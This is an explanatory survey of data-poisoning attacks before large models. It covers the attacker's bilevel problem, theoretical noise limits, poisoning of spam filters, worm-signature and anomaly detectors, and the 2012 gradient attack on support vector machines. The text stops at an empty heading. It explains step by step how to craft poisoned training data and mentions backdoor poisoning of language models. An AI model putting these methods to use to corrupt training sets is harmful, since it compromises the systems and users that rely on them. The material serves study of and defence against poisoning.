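# Data poisoning before large models: attacks on support vector machines, transfer learning and small networks, and the move to full-size training

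## What data poisoning is and how attacks are compared

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model errs in a way the attacker wants. Researchers have poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models, all of which learn from data that outsiders can influence.

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an email or a photograph into a guess at its class. In supervised learning, each training example has a label, the answer the model should give ("spam", "dog"). A loss function measures the gap between guess and label as one number, which is small when the model assigns the right label a high probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training set, usually by gradient descent,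 which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The developer then measures the test error, the share of mistakes on examples not used in training. A low test error is the usual evidence that a model works, but it covers only the inputs in the test set, and a careful attacker avoids causing errors on those.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by stage. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens afterwards, when the weights are fixed and the attacker changes the input, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph until the classifier mislabels it. Which attack is possible depends on what the attacker can change. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's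 email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, which rules out evasion, but can email people inside an organisation and so add to the data that trains the organisation's filter.

### The attacker's problem as a formula

Write $D$ for the clean training data, $P$ for the poison and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The attacker's problem is then

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta)$$

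Read aloud: choose the permitted poison that makes the attacker's loss as small as possible, given that the model's weights are whatever training on the clean data plus the poison produces. Term by term:

- $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons within the attacker's means. It limits how many examples the attacker may touch and how far each may depart from the original. For images the second limit is usually a perturbation bound ε, the largest change to any pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.
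- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, a number that is low when the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The poison affects it only through the weights.
- $L_{\text{train}}$ is the victim's ordinary training loss over $D \cup P$, the clean and poisoned examples together.
- $\theta^*(P)$ stands for the weights that minimise the training loss. The victim trains as usual and does not know that $P$ is there.

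This is called bilevel optimisation because one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The nesting also makes the problem computationally demanding, since the attacker has to train a model on each candidate for $P$ to score it exactly. To improve $P$ by gradient descent, the attacker also needs to know how the final weights change when one pixel or one word count in the poison changes. For some simple models, an equation gives this change. A deep network's weights result from many partly random training steps, so attacks on deep networks have had to approximate the inner problem or avoid it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, regard the other methods in their survey as heuristics for this problem.

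The loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ expresses the attacker's aim. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) defines two cases. An attacker who wants errors of any kind maximises the model's loss on clean held-out data, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ is minus that loss. An attacker who wants particular errors relabels the held-out examples with the desired wrong answers and minimises the loss on those. With a single target image $x_t$ and a chosen wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$, the second case reduces to $L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta^*(P))$, the form used in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020). *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), gives a version that adds the loss on ordinary clean examples, which penalises poison that ruins the model's general accuracy even if it causes the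 intended error.

Papers report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the victim model gives the output the attacker chose. Huang and colleagues apply this strictly. If the attacker wanted "dog" for a picture of a bird and the model outputs "frog", the trial counts as a failure.

### Where attacks differ

Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify attacks along seven dimensions, including stealth and scope. Differences in a few of these dimensions cause much of the difficulty in comparing published numbers.

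An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error in general, while a targeted attack changes the output on chosen inputs and leaves overall accuracy intact. Older papers call these availability and integrity attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still uses those terms and classes backdoors as integrity attacks. As NIST points out, an indiscriminate attack usually shows up in the accuracy figures that developers already monitor. A targeted attack on one photograph is much harder to notice because it doesn't show up in those figures.

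Backdoor attacks need a trigger, such as a small image patch, a word or a phrase. The poisoned examples train the model to connect the trigger with the attacker's chosen output, and the attacker later adds the trigger to an input to get that output. The attacker therefore needs access both during training and during use. But one backdoor can work on any input that carries the trigger, while triggerless attacks in the literature mostly target a single image chosen in advance. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, note that a triggerless attack could also target a whole collection of images. Huang and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for triggerless attacks, whereas Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, treat backdoor poisoning as one kind of data poisoning, which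 is now the more common usage.

An attacker who can set labels freely can carry out a targeted attack almost trivially, by adding the target image to the training set several times with the wrong label so that the model learns it. According to NIST, this is why researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the clean-label setting, where every altered example still carries the label a human would give it. Some real systems also limit attackers in this way. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis platform, but antivirus engines decide its label. *SAGE* (2026) observes that a clean-label example can also pass an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label. A clean-label attacker must rely entirely on small changes to the input, and uses optimisation to find them.

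Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing, but may be able to send the model queries. Grey-box covers everything in between. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model can train a surrogate model, design poison against it, and hope that the poison transfers. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. One lacks the victim's data and collects similar data, and the other has the data but must guess the learning algorithm. Papers use the labels inconsistently. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls its attack grey-box because the attacker knows the victim's architecture, but not its starting weights or the random order and cropping of the images. Cinà and colleagues classify surrogate attacks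 as "black-box", even though the attacker has partial knowledge of the data or the model. The attackers in two papers that both report "black-box" success may therefore have known quite different things.

Attacks are also compared by the amount of poison they use. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is that number as a share of the training set. If an attacker alters 500 images in a training set of 50,000, the count is 500 and the rate is 1%. In a set of a million images, altering 500 takes the same work, but the rate is only 0.05%. To reach 1%, the attacker would have to alter 10,000. Most of the older literature states this amount as a rate, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that equal rates do not make results comparable across datasets of different sizes. For language models, the rate can be very low. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model of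 13 billion weights with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training text.

Poisoning studies have often assumed that attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the literature with a survey of practitioners and reports that most poisoning papers altered 10–30% of the training data, while outsiders could usually reach only a small share in practice.

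### Four training situations

The difficulty of the inner problem depends on how much of the model the victim trains. For optimised, targeted, clean-label attacks, four situations can be roughly ranked by difficulty.

A linear model on fixed features is the easiest kind to attack. A simple spam filter, for example, might turn each email into a list of word counts and give every word one weight. Training never changes the word counts, so the attacker knows exactly where a poisoned email will lie among the others, and for many such models can work out how it will change the learned weights. Early optimised attacks, including the 2012 attack on support vector machines, relied on the attacker being able to solve the inner problem (training the model on the poisoned data) exactly.

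The next setting is the simplest form of transfer learning, in which the victim takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes its feature extractor (the layers that turn an image into a list of numbers) and trains only the final layer on new data. That layer is again a linear model, but the attacker now edits pixels and needs the extractor, or one much like it, to predict an edited image's features. With access to the extractor, Shafahi and colleagues altered an image of one class so that its features nearly matched those of a target image from the other class, a technique they call feature collision. When the task was to tell dogs from fish, one poison image per target was enough to get all 1,099 targets misclassified. Training moved the boundary between the classes to put the poison on the side of its label, and the target ended up on that side too.

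In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim continues to train all the layers, so the features change too. A single poison failed in this setting because retraining adjusted the early layers until the poison's features again lay among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach a success rate of about 60%. The explanation that the features adapt is more useful than the drop from 100% to 60%, which does not cleanly measure how much harder fine-tuning makes the attack. The two experiments used different networks and datasets, and the dog-and-fish task was unusually favourable to the attacker, with more trainable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801).

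Networks trained from scratch are the hardest to poison. All the weights start at random values, and the attacker knows neither those values nor the order of the training data, and has no existing feature extractor to target. Huang and colleagues found that poison designed on one surrogate network was specific to that network at that point in its training and did not work on newly initialised ones. When Geiping and colleagues tried the feature-collision objective on an 18-layer image network trained from scratch, with 1% of the data poisoned, it succeeded in 1.25% of trials.

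This order does not hold for other kinds of attack. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) reports nearly the reverse for attacks that aim to raise the overall error. When the poison had to remain a plausible image, a frozen extractor was much harder to poison than a network trained end to end. An attacker who can choose labels freely also has less need to predict the features, because a mislabelled copy of the target pulls the model towards the wrong answer whatever the features are. Terminology also complicates comparison, since Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" to mean training only the classifier on top of a fixed extractor.

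### Full-size models and production systems

A full-size model has an architecture and a training set as large as those in practical use at the time, whether or not anyone deploys it. A production system is a model or training service that an organisation offers to real users. An attack that works against one may not work against the other, and Geiping and colleagues tested the same method on both. They poisoned 0.05% of the images in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with ε = 8, and an 18-layer network trained from scratch misclassified the target as intended 80% of the time. They then uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model of undisclosed design on a customer's data. This time they poisoned 0.1% of the images and allowed changes four times as large. The attacker's label was the model's top prediction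 in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them. Five runs on one target are too few for a reliable rate, but the attack clearly affected the service, though probably less than it affected the researchers' own network.

Many deployed products are more complex than even a commercial training service. Practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) often described whole pipelines, sometimes containing several models, whereas research papers study one model in isolation. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) argues that a real adversary must also get through all the layers around a model. For poisoning, those layers include any collection, filtering and labelling of data before training.

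Production systems can be small and no harder to attack than experimental ones. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online service that checked PDF files for malware and let users confirm or correct its results. A malicious user could have submitted wrong corrections over time, without needing to make imperceptible changes to the data.

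## Before 2012: Spam filters, intrusion detectors and the first theory

In his 1984 theory of machine learning, Leslie Valiant assumed that every training example was genuine. A year later he dropped this assumption and gave an adversary a fixed probability of replacing each example with anything it chose. The adversary knew the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in full in 1993, Kearns and Li worked out how much of this corruption any learner could withstand.

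Let $\eta$ be the share of examples that the adversary replaces and $\varepsilon$ the error rate that the learner has to stay below. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the perturbation bound for images.) Under very weak conditions on the rules to be learned, success requires

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A learner can reach a target error of 10% only if the adversary controls less than one example in eleven, or about 9.1%. More computing power or data does not raise this limit.

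The proof uses two rules that the adversary can make indistinguishable. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between rules A and B, which agree about most mail. Under A, lottery messages are spam and newsletters are legitimate, while under B it is the other way round. Under either rule, 10% of genuine spam is of the disputed kind. If A is correct, the adversary replaces one spam example in eleven with a newsletter labelled as spam. Every eleven messages labelled as spam then include, on average, nine undisputed ones, one lottery message and one newsletter. If B is correct, the adversary inserts lottery messages at the same rate, which produces the same mixture. The adversary does the equivalent with the legitimate examples. However the filter classifies lottery messages and newsletters, under at least one of the two rules it will get 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail wrong. More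 examples don't help, because the mixture is the same under both rules. In general, the mixtures coincide when the fakes are as common as the genuine disputed examples, $\eta = (1-\eta)\varepsilon$, which rearranges to the limit above.

Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) restates the standard result that many efficient algorithms can learn to high accuracy when labels flip at random at any rate below one half. Against an adversary, Kearns and Li's limit is correct to within a constant factor, because they showed that a learner can succeed if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$. The learner chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large sample, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation. Learning also takes more data as $\eta$ approaches the limit. According to *Sample efficient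 strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, when $\eta$ is $\Delta$ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class of rules.

### Filters that learn from their attackers

Security researchers encountered data poisoning early because they regularly retrained their models on data that attackers could send. Spam and network traffic change constantly, so a filter trained only once soon goes out of date. An operator might retrain a spam filter every week on recent mail, which could include messages from an attacker.

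*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave the field much of its early vocabulary. It called poisoning a causative attack and used "exploratory" for attacks that leave training alone, including evasion. It also distinguished integrity attacks, which let intrusions through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. It separately classified attacks by whether the attacker cares about one input or many, although later papers often merged these last two distinctions. Under the 2006 scheme, getting a single competitor's email blocked as spam is a targeted availability attack.

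Worm detectors depended on attackers for their training data even more than spam filters did. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Polygraph, a research system, collected samples of a new worm's traffic and derived a signature from them, a set of byte strings that a network could use to recognise and block further copies. Another group had already spoiled Polygraph's signatures by getting crafted harmless traffic into the worm samples, but more accurate sample collection would have prevented that. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song found attacks that work even when every sample is correctly labelled.

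One version of Polygraph built its signature from the strings that occurred in every worm sample. The worm's author could exploit this by choosing $\alpha$ useless strings and including each of them in any given copy with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^s$ of the useless strings have by chance appeared every time, and Polygraph puts them in the signature. A new copy that lacks even one of them gets through, which happens with probability of about

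$$1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}$$

With 400 strings and $p = 0.995$, this comes to 70% of copies after 100 samples and 15% after 500. In a scenario that favoured the defender, a worm that Polygraph would otherwise have stopped at 0.5% of vulnerable machines reached 33% of them. Kearns and Li's limit is little help to the defender here because it concerns an adversary with a small share of the examples, and the worm's author wrote every example of the worm.

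An attacker could also make such a system block legitimate traffic. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, another signature generator. The attacker's machine first scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. It then sends packets that resemble ordinary requests for a resource, and Autograph learns to block those requests.

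### The attack on SpamBayes

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation retrained it periodically on incoming mail. The attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers, and all the attack messages were labelled as spam in the training set. Since they really were spam, this was what would later be called a clean-label attack.

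SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Before smoothing, the score is the word's frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and in legitimate mail. If "agenda" occurs in 5 of the 5,000 spam messages in a training set and 50 of the 5,000 legitimate ones, its score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. If an attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. Most words are rare enough that a hundred such messages can outweigh all their earlier occurrences.

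SpamBayes combines the scores of a message's most significant words and labels the message legitimate, spam or "unsure". Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's total score. The best attack message therefore contains every word that might appear in future mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings.

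With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter had become useless to most users by the researchers' judgement. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper gives a breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison:

| Attack | Legitimate mail still delivered | Marked "unsure" | Marked as spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
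| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

By Kearns and Li's formula, a 1% poisoning rate only prevents a learner from guaranteeing an error rate below about 1%, so nearly all of this damage came from the way SpamBayes learned. A fairly simple defence undid it by training small filters with and without each new message and rejecting the message if it caused clearly more errors. The defence caught every dictionary message, and the filter again delivered 95% of legitimate mail, but training took about a hundred times as long.

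The 1% figure also understates the attacker's share. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail. For a model that learns from word counts, the attacker was supplying most of the data. An operator who checked message length would have noticed the attack, although the researchers thought an attacker could adapt to such checks.

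Their second attack was smaller and harder to stop. For example, a bidder for a contract who wants the customer's filter to block a rival's offer could send spam containing words that the offer will probably use. In the 2010 tests, with 1% poison, when the attacker guessed half of the target's words, the filter classified only 5.8% of targets as legitimate. It marked most of the others "unsure", which matters less if the user checks that folder. When the attacker knew all the words, the filter sent 86% of targets to spam. The defence removed only 7% to 25% of the attack messages, depending on how many words the attacker had guessed, because it judges a message by its effect on known mail and this attack mainly affects one message that has not yet arrived. All these experiments used an archive of old email, but attackers have since tried to poison commercial services too.

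### Detectors that learn what is normal

An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that network operators could use to find denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of measurements varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal and looks for anomalies in what remains. An attacker planning a flood can send extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same route beforehand. The chaff adds variation on that route, so PCA includes it in the normal pattern and the later flood stands out less.

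The same group had tested this in 2008 with traffic data from Abilene, an American research network, recorded every five minutes on 54 links. After training on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. One week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the share missed, and a 10% increase brought it to 24%. The most effective chaff was heaviest when the route's traffic was already above average, which the attacker could observe at the point of entry. An attacker could also increase the chaff gradually from week to week, so that each retraining made the detector accept slightly more. The group called this strategy Boiling Frog. It needed much less chaff than the one-week attack and only moderately more time.

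Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied a simpler detector and derived exactly how fast an attacker can move it. The detector keeps the mean $c$ of $n$ past data points, accepts a new point if it lies within a distance $r$ of $c$, and updates the mean with each point it accepts. The attacker can add points but not alter existing ones, and wants the detector to accept a malicious point $A$ that is further than $r$ from $c$. The best strategy is to place each poisoned point on the line from $c$ to $A$, at distance exactly $r$ from $c$, because the detector would reject a point further away and a nearer one would move the mean less.

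Suppose the detector has a fixed window, so that the total weight of the data stays at $n$ points. Each poisoned point then moves the mean by $r/n$. If $D$ is the distance moved, measured in radii, then after $i$ points

$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

With $n = 100$, moving the mean by $2r$ takes 200 poisoned points. If the detector instead keeps all its data, the first poisoned point moves the mean by about $r/100$, but by the time it holds 400 points, each new one moves it by only $r/400$. Adding up these shrinking steps gives

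$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \quad \text{so} \quad i \ge n\,(e^D - 1)$$

The same shift of $2r$ now takes about 640 points. A shift of $5r$ takes 500 points with a fixed window and about 14,700 when all data is kept. Barreno and colleagues had published this exponential result in 2006. Keeping all the data makes the detector adapt ever more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining it, although the exponential result had looked reassuring. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point nearest to each new one, hoping to preserve the variety of the data, but in simulations the attacker's progress was still linear.

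So far the attacker has supplied every new point. If only a share $\nu$ of new points is poisoned, normal traffic keeps pulling the mean back, and it pulls harder the further the mean has moved. On average a new point pushes the mean outwards by $\nu/n$ radii and back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. These balance at

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

and the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack continues. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about 0.05 radii, while a shift of $2r$ would require two thirds of it. Solving for $\nu$ gives $D/(1+D)$, the same expression as Kearns and Li's limit, and for a similar reason: in both cases the poison has to balance the evidence from the clean data.

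Hiding a real attack did not require moving the mean nearly as far as $2r$. Kloft and Laskov used web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of known exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere, so by the formula an attacker needs 5–15% of the traffic to hide them. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Such a share is a lot of traffic on a busy site but might not be on a quiet one.

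The derivation unrealistically assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal traffic as its mean moves. Kloft and Laskov's longer report on the same work, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), drops this assumption. In it, the operator restores a safe copy of the model whenever the false alarm rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.1%, the maximum shift for an attacker with 5% of the traffic hardly changes, from 0.053 to 0.054 radii.

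The early attacks needed little computation because their targets were simple models whose response to a new point could be written down. One more message containing a word adds one to that word's count, a worm sample without a certain string removes that string from the signature, and a point at the edge of the sphere moves the mean by $r/n$. PCA responds in a more complicated way, but the direction in which extra traffic would pull it was still clear. None of these attackers had to retrain the model repeatedly to test candidate poison.

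## 2012: A gradient attack on support vector machines

In 2011 Blaine Nelson, Pavel Laskov and Battista Biggio were working together at the University of Tübingen. Nelson had worked on the SpamBayes attack, and Laskov had studied how far poisoned data can shift an anomaly detector. The three wondered whether attacks on very simple learners could also defeat the more complex algorithms in mainstream use, according to the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov later became a professor. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), Biggio chose the support vector machine (SVM) because it was popular at the time and had firm theoretical foundations.

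In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) worked out how an SVM's solution changes when a poisoned training point moves slightly. An attacker can use this to move the point, step by step, to where it does more damage. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML and won its Test of Time award ten years later.

### Margins and support vectors

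A linear SVM separates two classes, labelled −1 and +1. It gives each input $x$ a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the class from the sign of the score, so the boundary lies where the score is zero. Many boundaries may separate the same training data. The SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. Those nearest points, called support vectors, determine the boundary, and removing any other training point would not move it.

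Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, link this property to good predictions. If a boundary separates the training data perfectly, the expected error on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. That ratio could be as low as 3% on real problems. The same property helps an attacker, because a boundary that depends on few points can move a long way when one new point joins them.

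Suppose each input is a single number. The negative training points end at −1 and the positive ones begin at +1, so the boundary is at 0 and the margin is 1. An attacker adds one point at 0.6 with a negative label. The closest negative and positive points are now at 0.6 and 1, which moves the boundary to 0.8 and shrinks the margin to 0.2. The SVM still classifies all its training data correctly, including the poison, but it will misclassify any future positive input between 0 and 0.8. Adding a million more clean points below −1 and above +1 would not move the boundary back.

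### The cap on each point's weight

This strict version, the hard-margin SVM, has no solution at all if the classes overlap. Cortes and Vapnik therefore introduced a soft margin, which tolerates violations at a price. In the form that Biggio and colleagues attacked, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is small when the margin is wide. The second adds up the hinge loss, which is zero for a training point whose score is at least 1 on the correct side and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The constant $C$ sets the price of a violation. The solution has the form

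$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is the weight of one training point in the solution, so $C$ also caps the weight of any point. The last condition means the two classes have equal total weight.

With two clean points at −1, two at +1 and the poison point at 0.6, the poison point needs a weight of 12.5 to hold the boundary at 0.8. If $C$ is 12.5 or more, the soft margin gives no protection. With $C = 5$ the boundary moves only to 0.5, and with $C = 1$ it stays at 0, because the clean points' weights can change to compensate.

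A lower cap still does not make the SVM safe, because the poison's contribution to $w$ is its weight multiplied by its position, and the cap limits only the weight. The following table shows the effect of moving the negative-labelled poison along the line with $C = 5$. The last column gives the hinge loss on one clean positive example at 0.5 that the attacker kept out of the training set.

| Position of the poison | Boundary | Loss on the held-out example |
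| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 or lower | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.37 | 0.68 | 1.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 to 2.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 or higher | none: every input is classified as negative | 2.0 |

The loss has a peak at about 0.37, then a long flat stretch, then a higher plateau. Even in one dimension with five training points, the best place to put the poisoned point is not obvious.

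### Choosing a direction

The attacker adds a point $x_c$ with a fixed label and changes only its position. The attacker's objective is the hinge loss on $m$ clean validation examples,

$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

where $f_{x_c}$ is the score function of an SVM trained on the clean data plus the poison. This is an indiscriminate attack, and $L$ stands in for the error rate. The error rate itself is a poor guide because it changes in jumps: a small move of the poison usually leaves every prediction as it was. The hinge loss responds to small moves too.

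To find the gradient of $L$, Biggio and colleagues used the conditions that any optimal SVM solution satisfies. Write $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$, which is positive if a training point lies beyond the margin on its correct side. The conditions divide the training points into these sets:

| Set | Weight | Location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve points | $\alpha_i = 0$ | Beyond the margin, $g_i > 0$ |
| Margin support vectors | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ | Exactly on the margin, $g_i = 0$ |
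| Error support vectors | $\alpha_i = C$ | Inside the margin or on the wrong side, $g_i < 0$ |

Cauwenberghs and Poggio note in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* that a point in the error set may be classified correctly but lie too close to the boundary.

If the poison moves by a small enough amount, no point changes sets, so reserve points keep a weight of 0 and error points keep a weight of $C$. Only $b$ and the weights of the margin points can change, and they must change so that the margin points stay exactly on the margin. These constraints are enough to predict the new solution.

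In the one-dimensional example with the poison at 0.6 and $C = 5$, the clean negatives are reserve points, the poison is an error point with weight 5, and the clean positives are on the margin. The clean positives must have a total weight of 5 to balance the poison, so

$$w = 5 \cdot 1 - 5 \cdot x_c = 5(1 - x_c)$$

They also keep a score of exactly 1, so $b = 1 - w$. The held-out example at 0.5 then has a score of $1 - w/2$ and a loss of $w/2 = 2.5(1 - x_c)$. The loss therefore rises by 0.25 if the poison moves 0.1 to the left. The attacker can calculate this without retraining the SVM. The formula holds until the poison reaches about 0.37, where the poison joins the margin set and moving it further left reduces the loss.

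The general calculation follows the same reasoning. Let $K(x_i, x_j)$ be the dot product of two inputs and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and let $S$ be the margin set. If $u$ is one coordinate of the poison, such as the brightness of one pixel, then differentiating the optimality conditions gives

$$\sum_{j \in S} Q_{ij}\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + y_i \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = -\alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{ic}}{\partial u} \quad \text{for every } i \in S, \qquad \sum_{j \in S} y_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} = 0$$

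The right-hand side of the first equation is the direct effect on a margin point of moving the poison, with its sign reversed. The left-hand side is the change in weights and in $b$ that cancels this effect. The second equation keeps the classes in balance. With $s$ margin points, there are $s + 1$ linear equations in $s + 1$ unknowns, which a computer can solve exactly. The coefficients on the left are the same for every pixel, so a single matrix inversion covers all 784 pixels of a small image. Testing each pixel separately would mean retraining the SVM 784 times at every step.

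These changes determine how the score of each validation example responds. Adding up the effects over the set $V$ of validation examples that have a positive loss gives the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -\sum_{k \in V}\left( \sum_{j \in S} Q_{kj}\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial u} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u} + y_k \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} \right)$$

(The formula printed in 2012 omits the minus sign that the definition of $L$ requires.) Every term in the brackets is proportional to the poison's weight $\alpha_c$. If the poison becomes a reserve point, this weight is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the attack stops. The attacker therefore starts with a point well inside the other class's region, where its false label ensures a nonzero weight.

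### The full procedure

The complete attack repeats this calculation many times:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy an example of the class under attack and flip its label.
3. Add this point to the training data and update the SVM.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss hardly rises any more.

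Step 3 uses Cauwenberghs and Poggio's method for training an SVM one example at a time. It gives the new point a weight of zero and then increases it, while adjusting the margin points so that the optimality conditions still hold for all the old data. When a point reaches the limit of its set, the method moves it to the appropriate set and continues. The result is exactly what full retraining would give. Laskov had already worked on this method for ordinary uses such as monitoring network traffic. In *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (2006), Laskov, Gehl and colleagues sped it up by a factor of 5 to 20 but found that the time for each small update still grows with the square of the number of examples learned so far.

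Biggio and colleagues compromised by taking many tiny steps of a fixed size. The gradient is valid only while no point changes sets, and it is hard to calculate in advance how far the poison can move before one does. Algorithms of this kind often try several step lengths and keep the best, but here a long trial step could require a lot of computation to update the SVM.

They also had to limit how far the poison point could move, because with a linear SVM the loss may keep rising as the point moves outwards, as it does between 2.8 and 3 in the one-dimensional example. In their tests on artificial data, they kept the point within a box around the training points.

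### Curved boundaries

An SVM can also learn curved boundaries by mapping each input to a longer list of features, such as all products of pairs of pixels, and finding a linear boundary in that feature space. Cortes and Vapnik mention that a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 input variables may need a feature space with a billion dimensions. But the SVM's solution depends on the data only through dot products, so a kernel function can replace $K$ and calculate the dot product of two feature lists directly from the original inputs, without constructing the lists.

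This had been an obstacle for attackers. Earlier attacks on nonlinear learners, including Kloft and Laskov's, could construct the poison only in the feature space, and an attacker has no practical way to turn an arbitrary point in that space back into an email or an image. The 2012 gradient avoids the problem because the poison's position enters it only through the kernel. The attacker needs the derivative of the kernel with respect to the original input, which is easy to calculate for common choices:

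$$K(x_i, x_c) = x_i \cdot x_c: \quad \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_c} = x_i$$

$$K(x_i, x_c) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_c \rVert^2}: \quad \frac{\partial K}{\partial x_c} = 2\gamma\, K(x_i, x_c)\,(x_i - x_c)$$

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is close to zero for points that are far apart. A poisoned point therefore mainly affects the scores of inputs near it, and the attacker gains nothing by moving it ever further from the other data.

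### Experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits

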